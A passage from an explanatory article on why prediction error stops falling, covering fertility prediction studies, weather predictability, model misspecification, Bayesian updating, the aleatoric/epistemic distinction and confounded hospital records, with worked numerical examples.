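| F1 of the best entry | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 of a simulated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The register model scored lower than the survey model, even though it had some 4,000 times as many rows. The raw scores exaggerate the difference, because births were more common in the survey sample and F1 is higher when the event is common. After Sivak and colleagues matched the birth rates, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, too close to the register model's 0.59 to separate the two with confidence. However, when both models made predictions for the same people, the register model had the larger squared error.

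The survey's main advantage was a question that asked people whether they intended to have a child and when, which registers do not record. A model using only the answer to that question scored 0.64.

The best register model scored only 0.50 when trained on a sample as small as the survey's. More cases raised its score, but the gains were marginal beyond about 100,000. Two newer methods, a fine-tuned language model and a transformer trained on life histories, each scored 0.57, slightly below an ensemble of decision trees. Feeding the register model's predictions into the survey model raised the survey model's score from 0.63 to 0.68 on cases with both kinds of data. This gain came partly from the additional variables and partly from what the register model had learned from its larger sample.

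The simulated ceiling is an attempt to estimate the floor from biology rather than from models' failures. Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions were fully known, and left conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure to chance. The range in the table reflects different assumptions about how many births result from contraceptive failure. Some of what the simulation treats as luck may be genetic or environmental, which would put the true ceiling higher. The simulation also leaves out job losses, break-ups and changes of mind, which would put it lower. The best entries still fall well below the ceiling, so reproductive luck alone does not explain their errors.

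For the American families, Cantrell and colleagues trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes at age fifteen, again using 2,121 families. The median $R^2$ was 0.03. For the outcomes that the Challenge had also used, their models performed about as well as its winners. They used established methods, so newer ones might score better. Accuracy also depended heavily on the outcome. With the same families and surveys, $R^2$ reached 0.62 for height and 0.53 for household income. A simple regression on sex and height at age nine predicted height at fifteen nearly as well as their height model.

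The 2026 studies raised the limit on predictive accuracy slightly by combining data sources with different variables. Adding millions of rows or using a language model did not raise it.

### The price of a new column

Adding every available variable would not necessarily reduce total error. Lundberg and colleagues explain that more variables reduce irreducible error but can increase learning error, because there is more to learn from the same cases. Adding cases reduces learning error without changing irreducible error, and adding both cases and variables can increase or decrease error. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the formula would have 1,000 single effects and 499,500 pairs to estimate from 2,121 children.

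A simple case shows the trade. Suppose grades really are a sum of points per answer, so that there is no approximation error, and the answers are normally distributed around known averages. If the authority fits the points by least squares to $n$ pupils and $p$ questions, and the floor with those questions is $s^2$, its expected squared error for a new pupil is

$$s^2\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}.$$

Let the variance of grades be 225, as before. Forty questions bring the floor down to 180, and 200 further questions would bring it down to 170:

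| | 40 questions | 240 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 180 | 170 |
| Error with 2,000 pupils | 183.7 | 193.2 |
| Error with 20,000 pupils | 180.4 | 172.1 |

With 2,000 pupils, the longer questionnaire gives worse predictions than the shorter one, even though it contains strictly more information. The two predict equally well at about 3,640 pupils. Surveying ten times as many pupils also reduces the error more with the longer questionnaire, by 21.1 compared with 3.3 for the shorter one.

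Practical methods drop variables or shrink their effects to limit the error that extra variables add. Cantrell and colleagues had more than 15,000 variables after cleaning and let each model use at most 50. A regression on a single variable still beat the selected model for 31% of outcomes, which they attributed to the difficulty of picking the best model with so few cases. Their procedure also ranked variables one at a time, so it could miss variables that predict an outcome only in combination, like the two switches of the staircase lamp.

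### Choosing between rows and columns

Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition*, turn the trade-off into a procedure called ALMA. It handles one new case at a time, such as a patient awaiting a diagnosis, and assumes the available kinds of measurement are ranked by cost.

1. Predict from the cheapest measurements, and list the diagnoses that remain plausible. A technique called conformal prediction sets the length of the list so that it includes the true diagnosis in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%.
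2. If only one diagnosis is on the list, accept it and stop.
3. Otherwise, compare the model's epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty about this patient. If the epistemic part is at least as large, obtain diagnoses for more past patients like this one and retrain.
4. If the aleatoric part is larger, carry out the next kind of measurement on the patient.
5. Repeat until one diagnosis remains or the measurements run out. In the latter case, make no prediction.

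The justification for step 4 is the entropy version of the falling floor. With $x$ for the measurements already taken and $z$ for the new one,

$$H(y\mid x) - H(y\mid x,z) = I(y;z\mid x) \ge 0.$$

The drop equals the information about the outcome that the new measurement adds to the old ones. The second switch of the series lamp adds 0.5 bits. For step 3, Hoarau and colleagues show that epistemic uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, provided the model's beliefs concentrate as data accumulate. The uncertainty about the coin of unknown bias shrank this way.

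Their insect data show that more informative columns can matter more than additional rows. A model that used photographs and locations identified 59.0% of insects correctly after 20,000 training examples, while a model that used DNA reached 84.5% after 1,000. In hospital records, the model detected 0% of *E. coli* infections from basic facts such as age and blood pressure, 2% once it had blood tests and 40% once it had microbial cultures. For high blood pressure, the corresponding figures were 21%, 30% and 27%, so adding the cultures did not help. This small decline is consistent with the inequality, which applies to the best possible predictor, not to a fitted model's success on one disease.

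ALMA's weak point is the comparison in step 3. High aleatoric uncertainty means that the present measurements leave the outcome open, but the next measurement on the list may not settle it either, as the blood-pressure patients show. The rule also treats the two kinds of uncertainty as directly comparable, which Hoarau and colleagues call a reasonable default, and it does not weigh the cost of a label against that of a test. The 95% guarantee is an average over all cases, including those with long lists of candidates. Among the insects for which photographs and locations left a single candidate, the model was right 89.9% of the time.

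### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Physicists know the main equations that govern the weather, and the state of the atmosphere today largely determines its state next week. But observations are coarse, so two atmospheres that look identical to a forecaster can later diverge. For half a century, meteorologists have held that this makes detailed forecasts useless after about two weeks.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that small errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that smaller errors grow faster, which gave a reason to think that better instruments would not help much. If errors always doubled every five days, each halving of the initial error would extend the forecast by another five days, without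 limit. But if successive halvings added 5 days, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, the total gain could never exceed ten days, and a finite limit of this kind is the strict meaning of the "butterfly effect".

Estimates of the limit still vary. Some later simulations gave 15 to 20 days, while Physics World reports an estimate of around 129 days from work at the University of Miami and a partner institute.

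Vonich and Hakim tested how far ahead weather can be forecast, using GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from decades of reconstructed past weather. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, computed how each number in the starting state should change to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% every time. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. In a smaller set of runs, fitted to 32 days of weather, the forecasts met the customary standard of usefulness for 27.5 days and had detectable skill for 33.

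Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because finding the starting state requires data on the later weather. An adjusted starting state may also improve the forecast either because it is closer to the truth or because its errors happen to cancel GraphCast's own. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to another network, Pangu-Weather, its day-four forecast improved by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of that difference arises because Pangu-Weather cannot use all of the adjusted inputs, but much of the gain was evidently specific to GraphCast.

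Their follow-up, Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, shows how hard it is to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model. Over ten days, adjusting only the starting state cut GraphCast's error by 79%, and adjusting only the network's weights to each forecast cut it by 76%. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. GraphCast's improvement fell from 79% to 31% on a standard measure of pressure patterns, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. Even the 31% may come partly from compensating for errors that the two networks share.

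In neural networks that forecast weather, tiny errors do not grow explosively as they do in physics-based models. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the real atmosphere may also lack this "butterfly effect", at least for large weather systems. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, instead attribute its absence in the networks to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They trained identical networks on a simplified chaotic system. Networks given only the system's large, slow variables at long intervals forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks given the full data showed something like the effect, but their forecasts of the same large variables were about seven times worse.

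In this experiment, adding columns hurt because the extra variables let small errors grow, a problem unrelated to the number of rows. Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. Its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days in the 24-hour version and 2.0 days in the one-hour version, although the one-hour version must also run 24 times as often, which compounds its ordinary mistakes.

If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, GraphCast's slow error growth is weak evidence of how quickly errors grow in the atmosphere. Still, its adjusted forecasts followed the real weather for about a month, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no starting state could make a forecast do so. Researchers inferred the two-week limit from particular models of how errors grow, and it is less certain than its long history suggests. The lowest error today's forecasters can achieve in practice has not changed, because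 it depends on what instruments can record before the forecast begins.

Forecasters can also predict more than two weeks ahead if they leave out fine detail. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a network to predict only the slowly varying parts of the weather. It was about as skillful as the leading physics-based system, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

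## Models that cannot represent the truth

Even with unlimited data, most models' error stays above the noise floor because the model class is misspecified, meaning it does not contain the truth. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022) argue in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* that every model is misspecified to some degree, because every model simplifies. The practical questions are how large the remaining error is and whether anyone notices it.

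### A straight line through a curve

Suppose the truth is

$$y = x^2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. An analyst who does not know this fits a straight line. The curve falls on the left exactly as much as it rises on the right, so the best line is flat, at the curve's average height of 1/3. At $x=1$ the curve has a height of 1, and the line misses it by 0.67. At $x=0$ the line is too high by 0.33.

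The approximation error is the average squared distance between the curve and this line:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(x^2-\tfrac13\right)^2\right] = \tfrac15-\tfrac19 \approx 0.089.$$

Adding the noise variance of 0.01 gives a total error of about 0.099, which no number of points can reduce.

Statistical software also reports a standard error for the height of the fitted line. At $x=1$ the usual formula gives

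$$\sqrt{\frac{0.099\,(1+3x^2)}{n}} = \frac{0.63}{\sqrt n}.$$

These are typical results:

| Points | Fitted value at $x=1$ | Standard error | 95% interval | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.063 | 0.21 to 0.46 | 0.101 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.0063 | 0.32 to 0.35 | 0.099 |
| Unlimited | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.099 |

The correct value is 1, which is about 11 standard errors from the fitted value with 100 points and about 106 with 10,000. The extra 9,900 points shrink the standard error about tenfold but barely change the actual error, so the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong value.

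Changing the formula reduces the error far more than adding data does. If the analyst fits $a + bx + cx^2$ to 20 points, the expected error is about 0.012, an eighth of the straight line's error with unlimited data.

The standard error measures only the uncertainty in the line's position. To predict individual outcomes, the analyst also needs the spread of the points around the line. The estimate of that spread is $\sqrt{0.099}$, or 0.31, which is three times the real noise because it includes the error from fitting a straight line to a curve. This figure accurately describes how far the predictions miss on average over all values of $x$, but it is misleading at particular values. Near $x=0.58$, where the line crosses the curve, the stated spread is three times too wide. At $x=1$, the average outcome lies more than two of these standard deviations above the prediction.

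### The closest wrong model

The flat line is an instance of a general result, which uses a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth $P$ to a model $Q$ is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right],$$

the extra log loss that results from predicting with $Q$ when outcomes follow $P$. For the earlier model that gave a probability of 0.3 to an outcome whose true probability was 0.7, it is 0.49 bits. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For the best straight line, with its inflated noise, the average divergence from the truth is 1.65 bits per outcome.

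The model with the smallest divergence is therefore the one with the lowest expected log loss. Maximum likelihood picks the model with the lowest average log loss on the sample. As the sample grows, that average approaches the expected loss, and the fitted model approaches the closest model in the class. For a linear model with normal noise of constant variance, the closest line is also the one with the smallest squared error.

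Bayesian updating usually converges on the same model. It starts with a *prior*, a probability for each model in the class, and multiplies it by the probability that the model assigned to the data. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the *posterior*. If one model's expected log loss is $\delta$ higher than another's (in natural logarithms), the odds against it grow roughly like $e^{n\delta}$, where $n$ is the number of data points. For example, suppose two flat lines, at 1/3 and 0.4, have equal prior probabilities and the same noise of 0.31. The second line's expected log loss is 0.022 higher, so the odds in favour of the first are typically about 9 to 1 after 100 points and billions to 1 after 1,000. The odds against every other line grow in the same way, so the posterior concentrates on the flat line at 1/3, which is wrong almost everywhere.

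*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a broad version of this result, including for classes too rich to describe with finitely many parameters. The conditions are stricter than for a correct class. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by examples that it is not enough for the prior to give some weight to models near the closest one. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews regular cases, where there is a single closest model and the log loss is smooth around it. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) replaces the smoothness conditions on individual models with the requirement that the log-likelihood and the log of the prior be concave. Logistic regression, a standard method for two-class problems, has a concave log-likelihood.

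The posterior can have the wrong width even as a statement about the closest wrong model. Bochkina explains that the posterior's spread matches the real sampling variation of the estimate when the model is correct, but generally does not when the model is misspecified. The right variance is $D^{-1}VD^{-1}$, where $D$ measures how sharply the expected log loss curves around its minimum and $V$ measures how much the slope of the loss varies from one example to the next. Statisticians call it the *sandwich* because $V$ sits between two copies of $D^{-1}$. For the straight line with 100 points, it raises the standard error at $x=1$ from 0.063 to 0.074, because the line misses most at the ends of the range, where points have the most influence on its slope. The corrected standard error still describes scatter around 1/3, and 1 is still far outside the interval.

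When two wrong models are equally close to the truth, more data can nearly eliminate uncertainty about which is right without teaching us anything. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider two models of a coin, one with a 20% chance of heads and one with an 80% chance. The real coin is fair, so both are equally wrong. Each head adds 2 bits to the evidence for the 80% model, and each tail subtracts 2 bits. In 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, which gives 20 bits of evidence, or odds of about a million to one, in favour of one model. In 10,000 tosses, the typical figure is 200 bits.

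Suppose a model allows only two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time, and treats them as equally likely at the start. If the real coin lands heads 60% of the time, the 80% coin is the closer match, and the posterior will eventually favour it. But in about 6% of runs of 50 tosses, tails outnumber heads, and the posterior then favours the 20% coin. If the real coin landed heads 80% of the time, this would happen in fewer than one in a million runs. So misspecification can also increase the amount of data needed to identify the best available model.

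### When updating misses the best model

The delay is short with two coins, but with many candidate models, at least one bad model is much more likely to be ahead by luck at any given time. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) found that standard Bayesian updating could then stay far from the best model in the class for a long time.

In their simplest experiment, the candidates are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, all with normal noise of constant variance. To generate each data point, a computer tosses a fair coin. On heads, it draws $x$ uniformly between −1 and 1 and sets $y$ to noise around zero. On tails, it records the point (0, 0) exactly. The right curve, $y=0$, is among the candidates, which are wrong only about the noise, because its real variance is not constant. About half the points lie exactly on the right curve, and one would expect these "easy" points to do no harm.

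In one experiment, the posterior moved to polynomials of increasingly high degree as data points accumulated, and its predictions got worse. In a related experiment with 50 candidate variables, of which only four mattered, squared error was about three times the best achievable until the sample reached about 100. The posterior eventually recovered, but this took far longer with 100 candidate variables. When the noise was constant, as the model assumed, doubling the number of candidates made almost no difference.

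This happens because a Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all models that still have posterior weight, and the average can have a shape that no single model can produce. For example, wiggly curves that agree at $x=0$ and scatter elsewhere give an averaged prediction that is narrow at zero and wide away from it. The data have this pattern, but no single model in the class does. The mixture therefore has a lower log loss than the best single model, even though each model in it is poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. It is not a problem if the goal is low log loss, but it gives poor results if the goal is a good curve or a low squared error.

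Their remedy weakens the influence of the data. They raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, called the *learning rate*:

$$\text{posterior} \;\propto\; \text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}^{\,\eta}.$$

With $\eta=1$ this is standard updating, and with $\eta=0$ the data have no effect. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, chooses $\eta$ as follows:

1. Take a candidate value of $\eta$ and go through the data in order.
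2. Before each point, compute the posterior from the earlier points.
3. Record the log loss to expect from predicting the new point with one model drawn at random from that posterior.
4. Add up the losses, and keep the $\eta$ with the smallest total.

The random draw in step 3 makes the score favour values of $\eta$ that keep the posterior concentrated, because the members of a scattered posterior predict badly individually, even though their mixture can predict well. In the polynomial experiment with 100 points, SafeBayes chose an $\eta$ of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the experiments with 50 and 100 variables, it needed about twice as many points as it did with a correct model, as expected when half the points carry little information.

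In their 2014 report, Grünwald and van Ommen also found severe problems outside Bayesian methods, in several standard ways of choosing a model, including forms of cross-validation (testing on held-out parts of the data). Cross-validation worked for choosing $\eta$ when they scored it on squared error but failed when they scored it on log loss. Under misspecification, the best model by one measure may not be good by another, so it is safer to select by the loss one cares about.

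Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they did not prove the posterior never recovers, which would require infinitely many candidates and unlimited data. An earlier paper by Grünwald and John Langford did prove this for a more artificial classification problem. In Grünwald and van Ommen's simulations, the effect was smaller but persisted when the easy points were also slightly noisy. They cite later work in which SafeBayes clearly outperformed standard updating on several real datasets, but concede in their supplementary material that it cannot solve some problems of misspecification.

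McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that changing $\eta$ has no meaningful effect on predictions once the posterior has concentrated, as it does in moderate to large samples. This is compatible with the earlier results, because SafeBayes repairs a failure that occurs while the posterior is still scattered. But a lower learning rate does not help the analyst with the straight line, because any $\eta$ above zero leads to the same flat line given enough points.

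### A curved boundary between two classes

The straight line is a regression problem, with a numerical outcome. Alamri and colleagues ran the corresponding test for classification, in the simulated problem whose results for neural networks came up earlier. Each case has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, drawn from standard normal distributions, and the probability that it belongs to class 1 is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}, \qquad f = 3\sin 2x_1 + 2x_2 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2.$$

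The boundary where both classes are equally likely is a wavy curve. Logistic regression uses the same formula for $p$ but requires $f$ to be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so its boundary must be straight. Because the true probabilities are known, one can measure both how far a model is from the truth and whether it is more or less uncertain than it should be. The distance is measured by a Kullback–Leibler divergence with the roles of truth and model exchanged, which penalises confidence in outcomes whose true probability is low.

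The neural network grew more uncertain as it grew more accurate, and with 200,000 examples it came within 0.001 of the truth (in natural-log units). Logistic regression also improved with more examples, but it could only approach the best straight boundary, so a gap from the truth remained at every sample size, both in distance and in uncertainty. Even the best logistic regression was more uncertain than the truth warranted, just as the straight line gave a spread of 0.31 where the noise was 0.1.

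In the experiment on network width, the narrowest networks, with one or two units in each hidden layer, were still far from the truth after 20,000 examples and were also too uncertain. Someone with only these networks could reasonably have attributed the excess uncertainty to noise, since no amount of additional data would have removed it. The excess disappeared as the network grew wider.

The networks' uncertainty alone would not have shown which ones were good. When trained on the same 200 examples, networks of width 2 and width 64 were equally far from the truth, but the narrow one was too uncertain and the wide one was too confident.

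These simulations cover a single problem with two inputs, so they do not indicate how large such gaps are in practice. However, they are strong evidence that uncertainty that remains after adding more data can come entirely from the choice of model, because the truth was known and each result averages 100 repetitions.

### Aleatoric or epistemic?

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes two schools of thought on whether the error from a badly chosen model should count as chance or as ignorance. It illustrates their dispute with a linear model of quadratic data, much like the one here.

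One school defines aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model in the chosen class would still have after infinite data, which for the straight line is the whole 0.099. This definition follows from some researchers' requirement that epistemic uncertainty vanish with infinite data. The other school defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variation of the outcome at each value of the inputs, which is 0.01 here. The remaining 0.089 is then epistemic, because a better class would remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's classification of both gaps as epistemic fits this view. Kirchhof and colleagues add that many methods define epistemic uncertainty as the total minus the aleatoric part, so changing the definition of aleatoric uncertainty changes both figures.

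The choice of label affects what people do next. An analyst who labels the 0.099 "aleatoric", and takes that to mean irreducible, will stop working on the model, even though adding a single squared term in this example would cut the figure by about 90%. Kirchhof and colleagues warn of this mistake. An analyst could just as easily label the 0.089 "epistemic", assume that more data will reduce it, and collect another 10,000 points with no benefit.

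The second school uses the words more accurately, since the shape of the curve is not random. The first school's usage is practical because 0.099 is the figure obtained from a fitted line, and splitting it requires information from outside the class. But neither label identifies what the analyst needs to reduce the error. Alamri and colleagues argue that the question of whether uncertainty is reducible is incomplete unless it names the resource that is supposed to reduce it. A larger class can reduce the 0.089, but more points from the same source cannot. Alamri and colleagues report that Sale and colleagues (2026), who defend the traditional two-way split, also make that split relative to what can change in a given set-up. On that reading, the two schools disagree mainly about what to hold fixed.

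### Do large models solve the problem?

Modern neural networks are flexible enough to represent almost any pattern, not just a straight line, so one might expect approximation error to no longer be a problem.

The reply is right for this example. When the model class contains the true function, each coefficient adds roughly $0.01/n$ to the expected squared error. With 100 points, even a fifth-degree polynomial, which has three unnecessary terms, has an estimation error below 0.001, and it eliminates the straight line's approximation error of 0.089. More data also steadily improves the polynomial, whereas it does nothing for the straight line.

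The exchange is less favourable when there are many inputs or few examples, as with the overconfident wide networks trained on 200 examples. Kato and colleagues also point out the limits of the universal approximation theorem, which people usually cite in favour of large networks. The theorem guarantees that a sufficiently large network can represent the pattern, but not that training will find that network, and the number of units required can grow exponentially.

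Replacing one model class with another can increase approximation error, because the new class may lie further from the truth. Kato and colleagues recommend a sequence of classes, each containing the previous one, such as polynomials of increasing degree. *Structural risk minimisation* then picks the class with the lowest guaranteed error, which combines the error on the sample with an allowance for the richness of the class. As the sample grows, the method can use richer classes and get as close to the truth as the largest class allows. This addresses misspecification, but slowly, and it needs both more data and a larger model.

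A model can also be flexible in one part and fixed in another. Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* that training a network of any size on squared error amounts to assuming normal noise with constant variance. Classification largely avoids this problem because a network's usual output layer can represent any set of probabilities over a fixed list of classes. Numerical outcomes have no equally simple equivalent.

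If the outcome in the example is instead $+x^2$ or $-x^2$ with equal probability, plus the same noise, the average outcome is zero for every $x$. A network of any size, trained on squared error with enough data, will predict zero everywhere, because zero is the best possible prediction by that measure. But at $x=1$ the outcomes cluster around 1 and −1, and almost none fall near zero.

Cervera and colleagues give a practical case, a self-driving car at a point where its lane splits in two. Drivers in the training data went left or right, and the network steers between the lanes. In a simulated problem of the same kind, they compared three assumptions about the outcome:

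- Normal noise with a fixed variance led to the right average, and the model could be confident in it although the average was a useless prediction.
- Normal noise with a variance that depends on the input produced the same useless average, with a suitably large spread.
- A *normalising flow*, a network that can learn almost any shape of distribution, captured both outcomes.

They also trained a Bayesian version of the first model. Its epistemic uncertainty vanished across the range of the training data because the network had fit the average correctly, leaving no uncertainty about its weights. The posterior could not reflect that predicting an average was wrong. A flow avoids this problem but takes more memory, computing time and probably data, so here too other kinds of error replace approximation error.

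More data also does not correct a false assumption that examples are independent. Cervera and colleagues note that their steering data come from a short stretch of recorded driving, in which one moment resembles the next. If each distinct moment appears ten times in near-identical form, 10,000 rows carry about as much information as 1,000. A standard error computed from the number of rows is then too small by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, even if the fitted curve has exactly the right form. A model can also wrongly assume that the parts of a single outcome are independent, such as the positions of a robot arm's joints. The usual squared-error model with a fixed variance makes this assumption, so it can treat a combination of positions that never occurs as likely.

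A flexible model also depends on the process staying the same between training and use. Suppose the analyst has fitted the correct quadratic curve to unlimited data, and the true curve then rises by 0.3 everywhere, perhaps because someone has replaced a measuring instrument. The squared error rises by $0.3^2 = 0.09$, slightly more than the straight line's approximation error. More data from before the change would not reduce this error, however flexible the model.

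## Data that carry no information about the question

A learner can fail to find the truth even when its model class contains it, because the training data would look the same whichever member of the class were true. The target is then not identifiable from that source. More data of the same kind does not help, but a few examples of a different kind may be enough to identify the target.

### One hidden bit

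Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a very small example. Before any data exist, someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result, $J$, which is 0 or 1. Each case has an input $X$, also 0 or 1, and a label:

- at $X=1$, every label equals $J$;
- at $X=0$, every label is a fresh toss of a fair coin, unrelated to $J$.

All the training examples have $X=0$, but the task is to predict a label at $X=1$. For the school authority, $X=0$ might stand for the surveyed pupils, none of whom has attended a new tutoring scheme, $X=1$ for pupils who attend it, and $J$ for whether the scheme works.

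Any particular sequence of $n$ training labels has probability $(1/2)^n$ whether $J$ is 1 or 0. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 however large $n$ is.

The prediction at $X=1$ therefore stays at 50%. Its uncertainty stays at $\log 2$, which is 1 bit, or 0.693 in the natural-log units called *nats*, and its log loss stays there too. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric, since anyone who knew $J$ would predict the label perfectly. Write $Y_\star$ for the label to be predicted and $D_n$ for the training data. With $J$ in place of the parameters, the entropy formula from the coin of unknown bias gives, for every $n$,

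$$\underbrace{\log 2}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{0}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(J;Y_\star\mid D_n)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

One label observed at $X=1$ is $J$ itself, so it reduces both the uncertainty and the error to zero.

The learner has made no mistake here. Its model class contains the truth, it updates exactly, and the target has no noise.

### Why "epistemic" cannot mean both things

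Machine-learning researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty, following Kendall and Gal, as the part of a model's uncertainty that more training data removes, and they measure it by the mutual-information term.

Young proves that no classification of uncertainty as epistemic or aleatoric can satisfy both the measure and the definition in every case. In the hidden-bit example, the measure makes the whole $\log 2$ epistemic and the aleatoric part zero. But unlimited training data do not reduce the $\log 2$, so by the definition it is not epistemic. With only two categories, it must then be aleatoric, which contradicts the measure.

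The repair is to say which data one has in mind. For an acquisition class $\mathcal A$, let $\mathrm{EU}_\infty^{\mathcal A}$ be the lowest level to which any plan in the class can bring the expected epistemic term. If "same" means unlimited draws from the present source and "wider" means a class that also allows other sources, uncertainty divides into three parts:

- *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains even for someone who knows $J$.
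- *Sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty, $\mathrm{EU}(n)-\mathrm{EU}_\infty^{\text{same}}$, is what more draws from the present source would remove.
- *Mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty, $\mathrm{EU}_\infty^{\text{same}}-\mathrm{EU}_\infty^{\text{wider}}$, is what only data collected in another way would remove.

The 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty about the coin of unknown bias were sample-reducible, because more tosses of that coin gradually removed them. The hidden bit is entirely mechanism-reducible. If some epistemic uncertainty remains even with the wider class, these three parts do not add up to the total, and one has to name the remainder or widen the class again.

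Young's new contribution is a proof that the usual measure and the usual definition conflict. Young does not claim to be the first to notice that reducibility is relative. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) already observed that reducibility depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge, and that older writers counted expert knowledge, extra variables and the right model class as well as more data.

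### A drug that doctors give to sicker patients

Hospital records can have the same defect as the hidden-bit example. Suppose doctors want to know whether a drug helps. The hospital's records show who received the drug and who recovered, but not how ill each patient was. Half the patients are severe cases, and doctors give the drug to 75% of the severe cases and 25% of the mild ones. Severity is a *confounder*, meaning it affects both who is treated and who recovers.

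These invented recovery rates describe two possible worlds. In one the drug raises every patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, and in the other it lowers it by 10:

| Recovery rate | Drug helps | Drug harms |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, untreated | 25% | 55% |
| Severe, treated | 35% | 45% |
| Mild, untreated | 85% | 75% |
| Mild, treated | 95% | 65% |
| **Records, untreated** | 70% | 70% |
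| **Records, treated** | 50% | 50% |
| **Randomised trial, untreated** | 55% | 65% |
| **Randomised trial, treated** | 65% | 55% |

Three-quarters of the treated patients in the records are severe cases. If the drug helps, the treated patients' overall recovery rate is $0.75\times35\%+0.25\times95\%=50\%$. If it harms, the rate is $0.75\times45\%+0.25\times65\%$, which is also 50%. Untreated patients recover at a rate of 70% in either case. The records therefore have the same distribution whether the drug helps or harms, so collecting more of them cannot change the odds between the two possibilities.

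An analyst who took the records at face value would conclude that the drug lowers the recovery rate by 20 percentage points, which is wrong in both worlds. With a million records, the standard error of that estimate would be 0.1 percentage points.

In a randomised trial, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so severe cases make up about half of each group. With 200 patients in each group, the expected difference is 10 points in one direction or the other, with a standard error of 4.9 points. Such a trial would get the direction of the effect wrong only about 2% of the time, whereas a million records leave the direction undetermined.

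The same records can be used to forecast that half of the patients doctors treat will recover if prescribing stays as it is now, and more records make that forecast more precise. Whether data are informative depends on what one wants to predict, and the hospital wants to predict what would happen if it changed its prescribing.

An analyst can also estimate the treatment's effect without randomising, but only by making assumptions. If the hospital had recorded severity, the analyst could compare treated with untreated patients among the severe cases and find the 10-point difference either way. This works only if nothing else affects both who gets treated and who recovers, which the analyst cannot confirm from the records.

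Even without any assumptions, unlimited records narrow the range of possible effects a little. Half the patients received the drug and half of those recovered, so if everyone received it, between 25% and 75% would recover, depending on how the untreated half would have responded. Similarly, if nobody received it, between 35% and 85% would recover. The average effect is therefore between −60 and +40 percentage points, so the drug could be very harmful or very beneficial.

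Entropy barely reflects this ignorance. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely. A randomly chosen patient who is given the drug then has a 60% chance of recovery, which is an uncertainty of 0.97 bits. Knowing which world is real would reduce that by less than 0.01 bits, because a single patient's recovery is hard to predict in either world. But in a hospital with 10,000 patients, treating everyone instead of no one would lead to 1,000 more recoveries in one world and 1,000 fewer in the other.

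### One relevant example in a thousand

Training data usually include at least some relevant cases. For example, a few patients may have received the drug through a mix-up unrelated to their condition. Young calculates how informative such rare cases are, using a noisier version of the hidden-bit example in which a label at $X=1$ differs from $J$ with probability $\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the aleatoric part is the entropy of an event with probability 0.1, which is 0.325 nats. This leaves an epistemic term of $0.693-0.325=0.368$ nats. Training examples at $X=0$ never change the epistemic term. Examples at $X=1$ reduce it to an average of 0.146 nats after one example, 0.083 after two and 0.041 after three.

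Now let a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples fall at $X=1$. Young shows that after $n$ examples the epistemic term is still at least

$$\frac{0.368}{2}\left(1-\eta(1-2\varepsilon)^2\right)^n.$$

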